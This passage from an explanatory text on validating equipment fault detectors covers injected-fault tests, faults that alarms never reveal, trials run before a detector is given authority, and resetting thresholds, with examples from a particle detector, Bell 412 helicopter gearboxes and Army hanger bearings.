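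Another method is to inject faults by altering healthy recordings. *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) describes software that monitors the thousands of channels in a particle-physics detector. The test used a simulated instrument with 32 channels and eight types of fault, some too slight to detect. A machine-learning monitor caught 53.9% of the 2,720 faulty records, and rules written to imitate an expert's caught 33.2%. Neither raised a false alarm on the 80 clean records.

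| Injected fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dead channel | 54% | 100% |
| Random noise | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 59% | 88% |
| Clipped pulses | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong amplification | 62% | 45% |
| False echoes after pulses | 0% | 30% |
| Reduced light | 0% | 22% |
| Shifted timing | 0% | 21% |

With 80 clean records and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In a fleet of 1,000 machines with one decision per machine each day, that would be 37 false alarms a day. The 2,720 faulty records appear to be 80 records altered in 34 ways each, so they are weaker evidence than 2,720 independent records would be. They show how the monitor responds to many faults on a few healthy backgrounds.

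The 53.9% depends on the mix of faults that Benslama chose. If half the faults in service were reduced light, a quarter shifted timing and a quarter dead channels, the machine-learning monitor would catch about 41%. If half were dead channels and the other half were split equally between the two kinds of noise, it would catch about 95%. Benslama warns that no set of injected faults can put a limit on how many unforeseen faults a monitor will miss.

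### Missed faults that nobody sees

Service data can make a detector seem to miss fewer faults than it does if mechanics inspect only the machines that raise an alarm. They confirm or reject each alarm, but find a missed fault only if the machine breaks down. A damaged part that is replaced on schedule before it fails is recorded as healthy.

A survey of Bell 412 helicopters shows why error rates are hard to measure in service. In *Health Monitoring Survey of Bell 412EP Transmissions*, Tucker and Dempsey (2016) studied 20 aircraft, 12 with confirmed gearbox faults and eight with no known faults. They compared the vibration readings with the alarm thresholds to estimate the false-alarm and miss rates, then looked for better thresholds. Because the vibration indicators had detected all 12 faults, the sample can show whether a different threshold would miss some of them, but not how many faults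 had no visible effect on the indicators. Some of the other eight aircraft could also have had hidden faults. Tucker and Dempsey found that their method worked poorly on indicators that rose slowly, and they recommend methods that take time into account.

Inspecting some of the parts that raised no alarm can correct the estimated detection rate. Suppose a fleet's alarms lead mechanics to 99 real faults, and a workshop also dismantles a random tenth of the silent parts. If it finds two more faults, there were probably about 20 among all the silent parts, so the detection rate is about 83%, not the 100% calculated from alarms alone. Because this estimate rests on only two faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

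The Army has a programme of this kind at its overhaul depot in Corpus Christi, Texas. Inspectors record every fault in selected types of part as workers strip them down. This lets them find faults that the monitor and ordinary maintenance both missed, as well as sound parts that mechanics removed because of a false alarm.

### Repairs that erase the evidence

Acting on alarms creates a different gap in the records, because nobody learns whether a machine repaired after an alarm would have failed. If the crew repaired every faulty machine that raised an alarm in the invented fleet at point A, about 33 faults a year would never become breakdowns, while the four missed faults would. An analyst who counted only breakdowns as real faults would conclude that the detector had caught no faults and that all its alarms were false.

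Dismantling a removed part shows whether the damage was real, but not how soon the part would have failed. Engineers can learn more by running removed parts to failure on a test stand. Leaving an alarmed part in service to see what happens is acceptable only if its failure would be harmless. The swashplate bearing on the Army's test stand overheated over about five hours, so a helicopter with data downloads every 25 flight hours could have lost the bearing between downloads.

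### A trial before the detector gains authority

A trial in which the detector has no authority to act avoids most of these problems. Engineers freeze the software and the planned threshold, and the detector records every action it would have taken. All existing inspections continue. The Space Shuttle's vibration monitor flew this way before it had authority to shut down an engine.

The trial gives the cleanest evidence if the crew can't see the detector's output, because the alarms then can't influence repairs or inspections. Hiding the output is hard to justify if it might reveal a deadly fault. A compromise is to have a separate team read the scores and pass on only the strongest alarms. Another useful arrangement is the one in Benslama's software, where the machine-learning monitor is off by default and can't overrule the experts' rules when it is on. The software lists the channels where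 the two disagree, which are the most informative to examine.

The choice of which silent machines to inspect matters a great deal, because faults behind silent alarms are so rare that random inspections would find almost none. Suppose the fleet's managers want automatic shutdowns at a threshold of 3.09, which catches 70% of faults and misses about 11 a year. Among machine-days with scores below 2.33, only about 1 in 100,000 has a fault, so ten random inspections a day would have about a 4% chance of finding even one fault in a year.

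Inspecting every machine that scores above 2.33 during the trial is much better, and it also takes about ten inspections a day. The crew would find about 33 faults a year and learn that seven of them had scored below 3.09, too low to trigger the planned shutdown. The last four would turn up during ordinary rounds, in breakdowns or when mechanics dismantle parts they removed for other reasons. Inspectors shouldn't know the scores, since a high one could make them see damage that isn't there.

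After a year, the managers might have 26 of 37 faults above the threshold and 365 false alarms. If the readings are independent, the detection rate is then at least 55% and the false-alarm rate at most 0.11%, at 95% confidence. At the measured rates, automatic shutdown is better than having no detector if a missed fault does more harm than about 14 needless shutdowns, or about 20 at those limits. A year of data is therefore enough if the managers believe a missed fault is as bad as 100 needless shutdowns, but they need more if they think it is only as bad as 15.

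Records of past inspections can help estimate risk when faults are too rare to measure in a trial. *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, describes how engineers used 33,630 bolt-hole inspections to estimate the risk of dropping an inspection. Without the inspection, safety depends on how likely a critical flaw is to exist. If 33,630 independent inspections found no critical flaws, the rate of such flaws would be below about 1 in 11,000 at 95% confidence.

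### Three damaged bearings

Army engineers wanted to stop replacing hanger bearings at a fixed age and rely on a vibration indicator instead, but the tests still left much to judgement. Only three of their 22 bearings were red. The indicator was high for all three, which shows only that the detection rate is above 46% at the Army's 90% confidence.

The engineers therefore fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for lifetimes and strengths, to the three readings. From this curve they calculated that a threshold of 31.91 would catch 90% of red bearings with 90% confidence. That confidence depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which three points can hardly test. One of the 19 green bearings had a higher reading than two of the red ones, so no threshold could have caught all three red bearings without a false alarm. A different indicator separated the red and green bearings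 completely, but the engineers couldn't fit the same kind of curve to its readings.

The Army compensated by imposing conditions. Staff would have to review the data every 25 hours, mechanics would keep checking the bearing's movement every 250 hours, and the age limit on the bearing's flanges would stay. If the monitor broke down, the crew would have 50 flight hours to repair it before the old replacement age applied again. Engineers would also have to check every year that the threshold still met the 90% target. The helicopter's programme office eventually dropped its plan to extend the bearings' life further, because the 250-hour check was already the most common reason for sending them to the depot.

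### When to set the threshold again

Error rates hold only for the equipment and conditions that produced them. New sensors, new software, a redesigned part, heavier loads or a different climate can shift the scores. Even without any change, rates measured on new data can exceed the budget, as they did in 17 of the 60 runs in the power-line study.

Suppose a replacement sensor raises every healthy score in the invented fleet by 0.3 standard deviations. At point B, false alarms rise from about three a month to nine, and the crew might take weeks to be sure of the change. The number of scores above 2.33 rises from about 10 a day to 21, and they would notice that increase within days. Engineers should therefore track the whole range of healthy scores as well as the alarms.

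A shift in the other direction is more dangerous. If the new sensor lowers every score by 0.3, the detection rate at point B falls from 46% to 34%. The crew gets fewer false alarms, so the detector seems to have improved.

After a significant change, the detector should go back to advising until engineers have measured its rates again. A month may be enough to recheck the false-alarm rate, but waiting for enough new faults to recheck the missed-fault rate could take years. Stored recordings shorten the wait. When the Army's engineers propose a new threshold, they run it on past data to see whether it still catches every confirmed fault and whether it adds false alarms elsewhere in the fleet. They also compare new software with the old version on the same aircraft. Recordings from the old sensors can't show how a new type of sensor responds to damage, so engineers need to test the new type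 on damaged parts.
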